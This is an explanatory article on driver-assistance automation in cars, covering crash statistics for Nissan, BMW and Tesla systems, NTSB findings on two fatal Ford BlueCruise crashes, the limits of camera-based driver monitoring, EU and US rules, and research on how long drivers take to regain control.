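Drivers could pay less attention and still crash less often if the car made up for it. Insurers' data can be used to check whether this happens. IIHS (2024) reports two sets of studies of Nissan and BMW cars, one by its own researchers and one by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). HLDI collects claims from insurers of 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States.

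HLDI found that claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking than for those without. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, brought no further benefit. Among BMW and Mini cars, claims were 13% lower for those with warning and emergency braking, and 25% lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

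Most insurance claims come from minor bumps at low speed, where drivers seldom use partial automation, so a benefit on motorways could be hard to find in them. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. She included only the kinds that partial automation might prevent, and at first it seemed to help:

| Nissan Rogue equipment | Front-to-rear crashes compared with cars without these features |
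|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention also had 44% fewer crashes in which the car left its lane. But Cicchino found the same apparent benefit on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system and its lane centering works only behind another vehicle. The difference was also greatest in the dark. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good enough headlights, which the basic versions lacked, so the headlights probably explain at least part of the difference. For BMW, partial automation had no significant effect on lane departure crashes on any kind of road.

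IIHS's president, David Harkey, calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". This is fair as a warning to buyers, but the evidence doesn't show that the technology has no effect on safety while it is on. Neither organisation knew whether drivers were using it when they crashed. If drivers used it for a tenth of their miles and it prevented 30% of the crashes they would otherwise have had on those miles, their total crashes would fall by about 3%. These studies could easily miss a change of that size in either direction.

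The cars were also five to eleven years old when IIHS published the results. Newer systems do much more, which could prevent more crashes or lead drivers to look away more often.

### Tesla's comparison

Tesla's cars send driving data back to the company, which gives it more data on partial automation than most researchers have. From 2018 it published quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes. Cars on Autopilot went 1.46 to 2.35 times as far between crashes as Teslas that people drove themselves with features such as emergency braking active. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) puts the claimed reduction in crash rate at 43% from July 2018 to March 2021.

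But drivers used Autopilot mainly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile with or without Autopilot. Goodall took the mix of roads from the MIT data that Fridman and colleagues used. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, compared with 30% of manually driven miles. In a separate study of 3,500 American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off the freeway as on it.

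If a freeway mile has a crash risk of 1 and any other mile a risk of 2.01, the average Autopilot mile, with 93% of miles on freeways, has a risk of 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01, or 1.07. The average manual mile, with 30% on freeways, has a risk of 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01, or 1.71. Autopilot's crash rate would therefore be 37% lower even if the system had no effect on crashes. Goodall finds that adjusting for the mix of roads shrinks Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%.

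Even the remaining 10% may not be due to Autopilot. Drivers choose when to switch it on and may avoid it in heavy rain or roadworks. Goodall also calculates that adjusting for the age of Tesla owners would raise the reported crash rates by 11%, which matters for comparisons with the general public. Tesla published only the ratio between crashes and miles, not the number of either, so outsiders could not test these explanations. It then changed its categories in 2021, so the new figures cannot be compared with the old ones.

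Goodall's adjustment relies on a small group of cars and old software, so it cannot establish how safe Tesla's present system is. It does show that a company can publish a true figure that gives a very misleading impression. Carscoops reports that Tesla has since promoted Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more ambitious Level 2 system, as "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road". One 72-year-old owner told the New York Times that she struggles to see at night and that her Tesla had kept her from hitting a pedestrian. That may be true, but FSD still depends on her to correct it when it misses a pedestrian, and she cannot do that if she cannot see the pedestrian either.

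### The crash reports of late 2026

More reports of fatal crashes appeared in the autumn of 2026. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three in the United States in which one of Tesla's systems was on, according to filings with the regulator NHTSA. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about these crashes.

In September, NHTSA opened an investigation into Comma, which sells a device that adds hands-free driving to more than 350 existing car models. More than 30,000 vehicles have the device. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that the agency knew of five crashes, two of which killed three people in total. In some of the crashes, the car hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane.

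Whether three deaths is a high number depends on how many miles people drove with the device on. At the American average of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, three deaths correspond to about 294 million miles. Three deaths would match that average if 30,000 cars had each covered 9,800 miles with the device on, but would be ten times the average if each had covered only 980. A fair comparison would also have to use the death rate for the roads where people switch the device on, and NHTSA may not have heard of every crash.

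The same applies to Tesla's three crashes. A rising crash count may mean that the system has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that reporting has improved.

Individual crashes can still reveal how a system fails. If investigators find that a device repeatedly steers into stopped vehicles, whether or not its users are watching, they have found a defect worth fixing, whatever the crash rate. The Comma crashes resemble Volvo's experiment, in which drivers expected the car to deal with an obstacle and it did not. But a list of crashes doesn't show how often drivers intervened and prevented one.

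Counts can also leave out crashes that automation contributed to. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used FSD for years when he bent down to pick up his phone, mistakenly believing the system was on. His car veered into the oncoming lane and crashed, leaving him with broken bones and a concussion. He told reporters that before the crash he had "zero worries" at 20 miles per hour on Autopilot. A tally of crashes with the system engaged would exclude this one, and a comparison like Tesla's would count it as a manual-driving crash.

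## How cars check that the driver is paying attention

Most cars with partial automation have driver monitoring, a set of sensors and software designed to detect inattention and warn the driver. No sensor can measure awareness itself, so the system measures the position of the driver's hands, head or eyes. Engineers decide how long each may be out of position before the system gives a warning.

### From the steering wheel to an emergency stop

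The simplest monitors use a torque sensor to detect the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. Some cars have a rim that senses touch instead. Torque is weak evidence of whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, let alone whether the driver is paying attention. On the trip that killed Joshua Brown in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and registered torque for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

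Torque sensors also cause false alarms. The 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month in the study by Mueller and colleagues received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that for about half of these warnings, the drivers had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't moving it enough.

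A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence of attention. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, which NTSB describes, the camera sits on top of the steering column. Software estimates which way the driver's head and eyes are pointing and assigns that direction to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen or a side window. It counts the driver as attentive only when the zone is the windscreen. It therefore classifies a driver who checks the side window before changing lanes as looking away, but would count one who stares ahead while thinking about work as attentive.

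Ford's gaze estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. That is accurate enough to tell whether the driver is looking at the road or the central screen, but 100 metres ahead it amounts to about seven metres, or roughly two lanes, so the camera can't show whether the driver is looking at a stopped van or the lorry beside it. The camera therefore gives only partial evidence of what the driver perceives, and it would not have helped the Volvo test drivers who crashed into objects they were looking at.

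Ford's camera system also does not detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford's separate drowsiness feature monitors for irregular steering, so it works only when the driver is steering.

A timer determines when these measurements trigger a warning. Ford's software warns drivers after they have looked away from the windscreen for five continuous seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 156 metres. A shorter limit would catch more lapses but also trigger more warnings about harmless glances.

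The warnings then escalate. In the Mach-E, the first is a message on the instrument display, with a chime unless the driver is already looking at the instruments. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to 10 km/h, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines. A driver who responds to a warning is awake and has noticed it, but may not be aware of the traffic.

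Some systems also lock out drivers who ignore the warnings, so they can't switch the system back on for the rest of the trip. Lockouts don't deter everyone. In the month-long Tesla study, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

An emergency stop protects people from a car whose driver has fallen asleep or collapsed, but it can leave the car standing in traffic. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025 with a driver assistance system on. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla blacked out the crash narratives in its reports to the regulator, so the public cannot tell whether the cars stopped because their drivers had stopped responding.

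### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise on

Two crashes in early 2024 show that a driver monitor can work as designed and still miss a dangerous lapse. Both involved a 2022 Mach-E using Ford's BlueCruise in hands-free mode.

On 24 February, shortly before 10 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane. The NTSB could not determine why, though the Honda driver's blood alcohol was probably almost four times the legal limit. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or swerving, and the Honda driver died.

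Ford's monitor had warned the man twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. At the second warning, the Honda was about 267 metres ahead. If he had taken one second to react and then braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, he would have stopped in about 113 metres. The warning therefore came early enough. He evidently looked up, since no stronger warning followed, but he was soon looking at the central screen again, where the car was showing him the way to a charging station. The monitor recorded his last five seconds:

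| Seconds before impact | Where he was looking | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

He spent four of these five seconds looking at the screen, yet the software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Every look at the road, however short, had restarted the five-second timer. None of his looks at the screen exceeded two seconds, the longest that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for using a device in a car, but together they were dangerous.

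A 0.4-second glance can be enough to spot a hazard, but mainly for someone who expects one. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people watched short clips of traffic. When half of them contained a hazard, people could usually detect it in less than half a second. When only 1% did, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A nearly empty motorway at night is much closer to the 1% case. The driver later told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road". He may have been sincere, since people judge their own awareness poorly.

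The second crash happened on 3 March at 3:16 a.m., on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman drove into them at 72.4 mph, through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and killed both men. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08.

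Her car had warned her once, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the monitor recorded her as looking at the road and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the one picture it saved shows her holding what looks like a phone. Investigators reproduced her position in a parked Mach-E and found that the software could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road, because it estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, not what the driver is looking at. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, and the investigators could not examine the phone, so they describe phone use only as likely.

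She also had less time than the man in San Antonio. At her speed, the Elantra would have been in view for at most five seconds, and a car that swerved around it shortly before may have hidden it for part of that time. At 45 mph, she would have had almost eight seconds.

### Why the cars did not brake

Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars but never activated. Ford's system brakes only when its camera and radar together indicate a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. The equivalent data from San Antonio are missing because the module that should have saved them recorded nothing. Ford told the NTSB it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

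Adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that normally slows the car for traffic, could not help either. Above 65 mph, it is designed not to slow down for vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford says it chose this design because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing would endanger the traffic behind. Ford believes the rest of the industry makes similar compromises.

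This is a reasonable defence of the braking system, but it makes the monitor's weakness more serious. At motorway speeds, the driver was in effect the only protection against a stopped vehicle. The owner's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times and warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not specifically mention that above 65 mph the car will not slow down for stationary vehicles. A driver whose car has slowed for moving traffic hundreds of times could easily assume that it would also slow for a stopped car.

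The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was that the driver relied too much on the automation, became distracted, probably by the navigation display, and failed to respond. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane contributed. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction that also stemmed from overreliance. Her speed contributed, and so did Ford's design, which let her use BlueCruise at 27 mph over the speed limit. Her drinking might have caused the crash even without a phone, so the San Antonio case is better evidence about monitoring.

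The agency can only make recommendations. It asked Ford to change its new cars in these ways:

- Monitoring: warn drivers about short glances that add up over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time the warnings to keep eyes off the road as briefly as possible.
- Braking: keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on. Drivers can currently switch it off.
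- Speed: set tighter limits on speeding. Ford's speed-limit function is optional and lets drivers go up to 20 mph over the limit.

It also recommended that NHTSA require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The NTSB credits Ford for using a camera at all, and for restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways.

### How well the safeguards work

IIHS published its first ratings of such safeguards on 12 March 2024, nine days after the Philadelphia crash. Of the 14 systems in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), only Lexus' Teammate was acceptable. GM's Super Cruise and one of Nissan's systems were marginal, and the other 11 were poor. Few systems met all the requirements in any of these areas:

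| Area | What IIHS requires | Systems that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detect when the driver is looking down, has no hands on the wheel or cannot be seen by the camera, and, in hands-free systems, when the hands are busy | 0 of 14 |
| Reminders | Give two kinds of warning within 10 seconds, and add a third or start slowing down within 20 | 4 of 14 |
| Emergency procedure | Start slowing down within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out for the rest of the drive | 1 of 14 |
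| Safety features | Work only with seat belts fastened and with emergency braking and lane departure prevention on | 3 of 14 |

Seven systems did not give two kinds of warning within 15 seconds, and three took no emergency action however long the driver failed to respond. IIHS president David Harkey was somewhat reassured that at least one system did well in each area, which means the remedies already exist. Some of these remedies may need only a software update.

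The Mach-E was rated poor overall, but it came very close to meeting the monitoring requirements and met all those for reminders. A system that warns after five seconds easily satisfies a ten-second limit. But the driver in IIHS' test looks away continuously, so the test misses what happened in San Antonio, where the driver kept glancing back at the road. The test did reveal that Ford's systems failed to detect that the driver's hands were busy with something else, a weakness that probably mattered in Philadelphia.

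These ratings apply only to the models and software that IIHS tested, and carmakers were already changing some of them. But the pressure on carmakers is limited. According to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), its Top Safety Pick award depends on crash tests, headlights and pedestrian crash prevention, so a car with poor safeguards can still win it.

A system that passes a test is also not guaranteed to keep drivers attentive. IIHS and MIT lent 29 people a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks and recorded what they did on highways. The car's Pilot Assist system required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but they ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with it on than with it off, whether they used the system often or rarely.

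Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of the study, so the researchers compared three groups of drivers. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, which drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders, did not become more distracted over the month, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. The researchers had also begun to recruit people who did a lot of highway driving, so this result doesn't prove that the new reminders failed. It shows that drivers can be distracted for much of a journey in a car that reminds them to pay attention.

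The Tesla study offers an explanation. Its drivers looked away more as the month went on, but they also learned to respond to the reminders sooner. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. A carmaker that counted only the escalated warnings would wrongly conclude that its drivers had become much more attentive.

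Mueller, who led that study, considers reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior". But drivers learn to do whatever the car measures, such as moving the wheel slightly. Measuring gaze is better because looking at the road is at least part of driving, but the San Antonio driver's glances passed that check too.

### What the rules require in 2026

European rules are stricter. Since 2024, the EU has required new car models to have a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, whether or not any automation is on. In July 2026, it extended the requirement to all new cars, as the NTSB notes in a comparison with the United States.

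Cars with partial automation must also meet UN Regulation No 171, which requires them to warn a disengaged driver and stop if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation's definition of disengagement is close to the idea of situation awareness because it covers planning and deciding as well as looking. But a car can only estimate the driver's state from their hands, head and eyes, so in practice the regulation requires less than its wording suggests.

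Euro NCAP, a European programme that awards safety ratings to new cars, sets more detailed requirements. They are voluntary, but a car needs a monitor that tracks the driver's eyes to get the highest rating. The monitor should do the following:

- Warn after three seconds of continuous looking away.
- Detect repeated short glances that add up to ten seconds within any 30.
- Restart the count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds.
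- Detect a driver using a phone, including one held high on the steering wheel.

These requirements address both failures in the BlueCruise crashes, but they might not have saved the Honda driver. Counting from the start of the lapse that led to the second warning, the Ford driver is known to have looked away for at least nine seconds, one short of Euro NCAP's limit. Nobody knows where he looked in the three seconds between that warning and the start of the detailed recording. If he looked at the screen for even one of those seconds, a monitor built to these requirements would have warned him again, but perhaps too late for him to stop.

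Europe's current dispute is about Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Popa reports that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system in April 2026 under Regulation 171 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how RDW assessed the driver monitoring. According to emails described in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla had pressed RDW to scale back the review and had objected to a €365,000 bill.

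A committee of EU member states must decide whether to extend the approval to the whole EU. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads because of a single national approval. Germany's transport minister, however, wants the EU to approve the system quickly, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026).

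Tesla has made concessions. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, this reduces the car's top speed from 75 to 55 km/h. The change resembles what the NTSB asked of Ford, and it gives an inattentive driver more time to look up.

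Tesla has also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The committee put off a decision in October and may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission wants further safety changes first.

The new name may affect how closely drivers pay attention. NTSB cites an IIHS survey in which 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their partial automation as fully self-driving. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more non-driving activities. The survey can't separate the effect of a name from that of the technology, but it is harder for a monitor to keep drivers attentive if they believe the car doesn't need their help.

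The United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring. NTSB recommended in 2020 that NHTSA develop one with SAE International, but SAE showed little interest. NHTSA has continued its own research and presented some early results in November 2025. Congress also ordered NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring all new cars to have technology to prevent impaired driving. NHTSA missed that deadline and, under its latest schedule, plans to finish analysing public comments in November 2026.

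US rules also do not require cars to record whether partial automation was on during a crash. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such a requirement. Investigators needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was on in the two crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. Carmakers that do not hear about such crashes can't learn from them how their monitors fail.

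*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. These 43 cases cannot show how common the problem is, since nobody knows how many drivers the monitoring woke up. Still, a sleeping driver ought to be one of the easiest cases for a camera to detect.

### What better monitoring could add

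The most obvious improvements are to add up short glances away from the road and to require a longer look at the road before restarting the timer. Both use information that cars with cameras already have. They will also produce more warnings, including some for drivers who were checking a mirror or had already seen the hazard. Drivers who find the warnings annoying may respond to them without thinking.

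A more ambitious approach is to estimate the driver's mental load, as Fridman's prototype does with a camera. This might identify a driver who is looking at the road while absorbed in a phone call, whom a gaze monitor would rate as attentive. But a driver can have a high mental load without being aware of the road, so someone thinking hard about a tax return could get the same score as someone thinking hard about a complicated junction. A low score could mean that the driver has stopped supervising the car, or only that the road is easy.

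NTSB considers monitoring only part of the solution and thinks it is better to design cars that keep drivers involved. It cites research in which drivers were more engaged when they shared the steering with the car, partly because they could feel that the car did not follow the lane perfectly. Only systems that require hands on the wheel offer this benefit. Neither Ford driver was using BlueCruise's cooperative steering before the crash.

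Better automatic braking would help even when driver monitoring fails. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph, and to brake automatically at up to about 90 mph, including at night. The NTSB calculates that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph. According to a study it cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

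## How long drivers need to take back control

A driver who looks up at a warning still has several things to do before she can drive safely. Suppose a woman is reading on her phone in a Level 3 car at 110 km/h, and roadworks close her lane ahead. The car issues a takeover request, and she goes through these stages:

1. Notice: she hears the request and realises that she has to drive.
2. Look up: her eyes move from the phone to the road.
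3. Rebuild the picture: she finds the roadworks, the lorry in the next lane and the car coming up behind it.
4. Decide: she chooses between braking and changing lanes.
5. Act: she puts down the phone, gets her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals, and steers or brakes.
6. Steady the car: she corrects the first movement until the car is following the road smoothly again.

Some of these stages overlap. Van Dintel explains in *Highly Automated Driving* (2019), a master's thesis from Delft, that the mental and physical work happen in parallel, so a driver can put down the phone while studying the traffic.

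### The time condition

The time budget, which runs from the request to the moment when the driver must have control, has to cover all six stages, counting any overlap only once:

time budget ≥ takeover time + time to complete the manoeuvre and steady the car

Most studies measure only the takeover time, which runs from the car's request to take over to the driver's first deliberate action. Researchers often define that action as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. At that point the car has barely begun to slow or change direction.

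Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds to take back control. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 214 metres in that time. If a driver decides to stop before roadworks at that distance, and the car holds its speed until she brakes, she has to start braking within 4.8 seconds, because hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 67 metres. If she starts after six seconds, she reaches the roadworks at about 81 km/h.

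In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. They divide the time budget into the takeover time, which ends when the driver first touches the controls, and the buffer, which is the time left after that. For the experiments that led to a recommended time budget, they calculate that the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds. On these figures, drivers need more than twice as long after they first touch the controls as before. However, the recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a good takeover.

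Some cars do not come close to meeting the condition. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their automatic steering could not handle. One car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 15 metres in half a second. A driver who was already watching the car drift might have corrected the steering in time, but one who was reading could not.

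### Why the average is a poor guide

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. With that average takeover time, the woman with the phone would start to brake with two seconds to spare.

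The comparisons within studies show how much the conditions matter:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Request by sound instead of by a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster | 43 m |
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower | 41 m |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower | 41 m |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | 1.19 s slower | 36 m |
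| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | 31 m |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower | 15 m |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower | 9 m |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers holding a device take much longer to take back control, which suggests that much of the delay is physical. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive the request and think about it.

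Drivers take over more slowly when they have a larger time budget because they use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. Takeover time alone therefore does not show whether a driver was unable to respond sooner or saw no need to.

A figure of 2.72 seconds may well be too optimistic for a real emergency. Drivers who never reacted have no takeover time, so the averages leave them out. Most of the studies also tested the same people under more than one condition, and people respond about a second faster the second time. A car owner may drive for months before her first urgent request. But nearly all the experiments used simulators, where people may respond more slowly because they know they can't get hurt.

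Even an accurate average would be the wrong number to design for, because it hides the slowest drivers. Suppose nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and a tenth takes 12. Their average of 3 seconds is within the woman's limit of 4.8, but the tenth driver hits the roadworks. In real takeovers, too, most drivers are fairly quick and a few are very slow. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot establish a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

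Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent. In a simulator, 26 people travelled along a motorway at 70 mph while either watching the automated system or reading a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those reading the newspaper were slower and varied more. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest of these times and about 800 metres in the longest.

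The slowest driver could probably have responded sooner but had no reason to hurry. The requests also came only 30 to 45 seconds apart, so nobody had been away from driving for long. But the spread in response times matters for routine handovers, such as one before a motorway exit. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton urges designers to accommodate the whole range instead of the average. Eriksson adds that if designers gave drivers only the seven seconds or so common in emergency experiments, some would swerve or brake harshly needlessly.

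Giving every driver half a minute would create another problem, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, as Liang and colleagues point out. They favour a time budget that adapts to the driver. The car predicts how long the driver will need and adds a buffer. A camera could detect, for instance, that the driver is holding a phone. This should work well for a motorway exit that the car can anticipate several kilometres ahead, but it can't give the driver more time when the car detects a hazard late.

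### Why a quick response can be a bad one

A driver who has just taken over has no recent feel for how the car responds and may not have looked properly before making the first movement. If she turns the wheel too far, she finds out only when the car is already heading for the wrong lane.

Van Dintel cites simulator studies in which drivers with short time budgets reacted in time, but checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less. When they had to avoid an obstacle, they overshot the lane they were aiming for and took a while to stop weaving. Zhang and colleagues also found several studies that recorded fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering. A short takeover time may even indicate danger, because people react fastest when a crash is close.

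Researchers know less about how long situation awareness takes to return. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers still had low awareness when given seven seconds to take over. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues cite a simulator study in which awareness was higher when drivers had more time. Neither result shows how long drivers need to regain full awareness.

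Steering measurements are more exact, but they are only indirect evidence of a driver's awareness. In one study that van Dintel cites, drivers needed six to nine seconds after the request to take over before they held a steady position in the lane. In another, their small, rapid steering corrections took up to 40 seconds to settle, in which time a car at 110 km/h travels more than a kilometre. A driver may hold the lane well without knowing about the motorcycle behind her, or she may know everything that matters and still need a moment to get used to the steering.

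Recordings from real roads suggest that the danger often peaks after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with partial automation. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. For each, they calculated the time to collision, which is how soon the two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of the cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

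This does not prove that the automation made these moments more dangerous, because in any car a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. But in a larger set of 6,206 takeovers, drivers had begun to act before the system switched off in about two-thirds of those that involved braking or steering. If margins shrink even when many drivers intervene on their own initiative rather than in response to an alarm, a car should keep its collision protection active through the handover and for some seconds after.

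### Hazards, mental load and reminders

The time a driver needs after the first touch depends heavily on what is in the road. In Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues' *When Context Dominates* (2026), 38 people took over a simulated car after a spoken request. In some trials a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped there, and in others a stopped or crashed vehicle blocked the left lane. Before the request, participants held a conversation, did a memory task or only monitored the car.

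With the pedestrian, drivers took about 15 seconds from their first action until they had stopped or got past, about 6.5 seconds longer than with the crashed vehicle. A driver can choose a path past a stationary obstacle and follow it, but a pedestrian may move again, and the driver then has to change the plan.

Neither the conversation nor the memory task significantly changed this duration. The result offers limited reassurance because Azimi and colleagues measured from the driver's first action, which excludes any delay a conversation might cause in noticing or understanding the request. Both tasks also left the drivers' eyes and hands free, unlike using a phone.

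More surprisingly, drivers rated the takeovers as less mentally demanding after the memory task than after monitoring the car with nothing else to do. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to go wrong may itself be demanding. They also suggest that drivers may have neglected the memory task to watch the road, in which case the experiment did not impose the mental load it was meant to test.

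Azimi and colleagues recommend earlier or more urgent takeover requests when the hazard is a pedestrian. This makes sense if the car detects the pedestrian well in advance, but it offers little help when someone steps out from behind a van.

Another idea is to prepare drivers with a reminder before the takeover request. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried this with the smell of peppermint in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*. Participants sat through 20 minutes of monotonous simulated driving at 90 km/h, then heard a beep signaling them to take over, with a stationary vehicle ahead. An experimenter either released no scent or released it on a cue, which came with the beep or three seconds before it.

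| Arrangement | Average takeover time | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.78 s | 6 of 12 |
| Scent cue with the beep | 3.18 s | 7 of 13 |
| Scent cue three seconds earlier | 2.12 s | 3 of 8 |

The early scent appears to help, but the experiment cannot establish that. Equipment failures left only 33 of the 54 planned trials, and the average for the early scent comes from six takeovers. Only two of the eight drivers in that group reported smelling anything. Each arrangement also used a different version of the driving scenario. Wang, Luo and colleagues present the results as ideas to test rather than as a ranking of the arrangements.

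Drivers crashed in 16 of the 33 trials, even though the recorded takeover times averaged only about 3.1 seconds. The scenario was deliberately hard, so this crash rate is not an estimate of how often real takeovers fail, but it does show that a short takeover time does not guarantee a safe takeover.

### Handing over only part of the control

If drivers struggle in the first seconds, the car could keep helping instead of giving up control all at once. Zhou and colleagues tested a simple version of this with 32 people in a simulator. After the takeover request, software gave equal weight to the driver's commands and to those of a model built from an experienced driver's recorded driving. The weights stayed equal until the danger had passed, rather than shifting gradually toward the driver.

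The participants faced two kinds of event. In the ordinary kind, the automation failed for a reason unrelated to traffic, such as a broken sensor, and the car ahead braked hard one second later. In the urgent kind, the car ahead braked hard just as the driver was asked to take back control.

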